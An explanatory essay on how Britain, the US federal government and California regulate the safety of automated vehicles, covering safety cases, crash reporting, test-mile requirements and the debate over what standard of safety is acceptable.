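Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a vehicle to pass a "self-driving test" before ministers can authorise it. As Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) explains, the vehicle must be able to travel autonomously, safely and legally. Under the Act, a vehicle travels "safely" if it travels to an acceptably safe standard and "legally" if its risk of committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low, but neither definition includes a numerical threshold.

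A statement of safety principles will guide the decision, and ministers will also use it to monitor vehicles after authorisation. The government's draft covers vehicle control, hazards, traffic rules, other road users and road conditions. BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association, reports that the consultation ran until 9 September and that Parliament is due to consider the final statement in 2027. The Act makes it an offence for a company to withhold safety information or give false information, which matters because the system depends on the company's own evidence.

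Under US federal rules, a company does not need NHTSA's approval to put a driverless car on the road if the car has ordinary controls and meets existing vehicle standards. The manufacturer itself certifies that the car meets those standards, none of which yet tests how well an automated system drives. NHTSA can investigate afterwards and order a recall.

A vehicle that doesn't meet the standards, for example because it has no steering wheel or pedals, needs an exemption. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) describes a new process that lets the agency approve a small operation first and change the conditions as the system develops. This resembles a safety case for a narrow set of conditions that the company widens as it gathers evidence.

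A 2021 NHTSA order requires companies to report crashes. From June 2025, when a shorter version took effect, to the end of that year, the agency received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems and 787 involving driver assistance. By July 2026, its follow-up had helped open seven investigations and prompt seven recalls. The order therefore helps the agency find faults, but the reports alone cannot give a crash rate because companies do not have to report their mileage.

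In March 2026 NHTSA began work on performance requirements for automated driving. By law, a federal vehicle standard must be stated in objective terms and have objective test procedures. That may make the UN approach hard to adopt, since judging a safety case takes expert opinion. The United States voted for the UN rules in June, but NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) notes that a country can decline to adopt such a rule if it gives written reasons.

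Congress has considered the SELF DRIVE Act, which would require manufacturers to prepare a safety case and would override state bans on automated vehicles. According to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Contextualizing Current Congressional Efforts on Autonomous Vehicles*, the bill would also create a national database of safety information. A House subcommittee advanced it by 12 votes to 11 in February 2026. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reports that the bill's Democratic co-sponsor, Debbie Dingell, withdrew her support and voted against it, but still expected the parties to agree on a law.

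The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, objected that companies would not have to submit their safety cases to NHTSA. This is a serious weakness, because a company could satisfy the requirement with a document that no outsider had checked. A safety case can miss serious hazards, as the Nimrod's did.

Other bills are narrower. In May, a House committee voted 62 to 2 for a transport bill that includes the first federal framework for automated trucks, according to Holland & Knight (2026). In July, Representative Kevin Mullin introduced a bill to set national standards for how automated vehicles behave around emergency crews (ABC7 San Francisco, *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis*, 2026).

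California's DMV finalised stricter rules on 28 April 2026. A company must test with a safety driver, then without one, and then apply to deploy its vehicles commercially. Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* reports that each phase requires at least 50,000 test miles for light vehicles or 500,000 for heavy ones, and that applicants must submit a structured safety case.

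Meeting the mileage requirement proves little by itself. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a crash would rule out only rates above 60 crashes per million miles. That is about 15 times the police-reported crash rate that the insurers' institute found for human drivers in Waymo's areas. The miles can expose obvious problems, but most of the argument for safety has to come from the safety case.

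California's rules are stronger on oversight after approval. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, companies must report miles travelled and collisions, and the department can limit a fleet's size, location, speed or weather conditions. This lets the department respond to a specific weakness without shutting down a whole service, as it did with Waymo's freeway driving in November.

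### How safe is safe enough?

A safety case also has to define "acceptably safe", and people disagree on how. The most lenient common standard requires an automated car to crash less often than the average human driver. Developers prefer this standard because it measures whether replacing human drivers reduces harm overall, and Waymo's record already meets it for injuries.

British law and the UN rules set a higher standard, that of a "careful and competent" driver. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* traces the phrase to the legal benchmark for judging human drivers. The standard excludes drunk and distracted drivers, but regulators have no crash rate for careful drivers to compare against. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* proposes letting manufacturers choose and explain their own method, with no method presumed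 better, so two companies could meet different standards under the same name.

One method is to model how a careful driver would react, as guidance in an earlier UN regulation on automated lane keeping, No. 157, does. When another car cuts in, the model driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. If the other car is 10 metres ahead and the gap is closing at 10 metres per second, the cars touch after 1 second, before the model driver has braked. An automated car that crashed in the same situation would have done no worse than the model driver. This gives testers a clear answer for cut-ins, but a real careful driver might have noticed the other car drifting and slowed down earlier.

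Koopman argues that no comparison of crash rates is enough by itself. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2022), and with the legal scholar William Widen in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), he objects that a good average can hide harm that people would not accept. It can shift risk from one group to another, as in this invented example:

| | Human drivers | Automated cars |
|---|---|---|
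| Deaths of people in cars | 80 | 30 |
| Deaths of pedestrians | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 100 | 60 |

The automated cars cut deaths by 40% but kill 50% more pedestrians, who don't get the benefit of riding in them. Koopman also argues that a good record should not excuse careless driving. Years of safe driving would not get a person off in court for running a red light, and he thinks a company should have the same duty of care. Waymo's cars were illegally passing school buses in Austin at a time when they had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

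Some critics go further and say that automated cars should not introduce new kinds of harm, such as when the Cruise taxi dragged a pedestrian. As an absolute rule, this would block almost any safety technology. NHTSA estimates that front airbags saved more than 50,000 lives in the United States by 2017, but early airbags also killed some people, many of them children, in crashes they would otherwise have survived. Regulators kept airbags and required safer designs. That supports a more moderate rule: a new kind of harm does not automatically rule out a technology, but its makers have to fix it even if the overall record is good.

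The main argument against a high safety standard is that delay also leads to deaths. Representative Gus Bilirakis, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026), called automated vehicles "a tool to save lives by reducing human error". In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra, who co-wrote RAND's study of test miles, and David Groves modelled many possible futures. They found that allowing automated cars once they were 10% safer than average drivers usually saved more lives than waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. In some of these futures, the difference was hundreds of thousands of lives over several decades.

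The argument against delay is strong when the cars are known to be much safer. Suppose human drivers would cause 2,000 deaths a year over the distance that automated cars are ready to drive. If the cars are 80% safer, a year's delay results in 1,600 more deaths. If they are 10% safer, it results in 200 more, and if they turn out to be 10% more dangerous, it prevents 200.

Nobody could confirm a 10% improvement in fatal crashes before deployment, because measuring a death rate that precisely would require data on nearly 400 deaths, or about 35 billion miles of driving at the rate RAND used. A regulator who required a 10% improvement would have to rely on indirect evidence, such as injury crashes and the safety case. Kalra and Groves also assumed that early deployment would help the cars improve. It can instead hinder improvement if a company loses its permits after a serious crash, as Cruise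 did.

The harm caused by delay is a good reason to allow cars that are clearly safer than human drivers before they are nearly perfect, but a much weaker reason to tolerate a known fault. The Austin school district asked Waymo to pause during school bus hours, which would have stopped its cars for only a few hours a day in one city.
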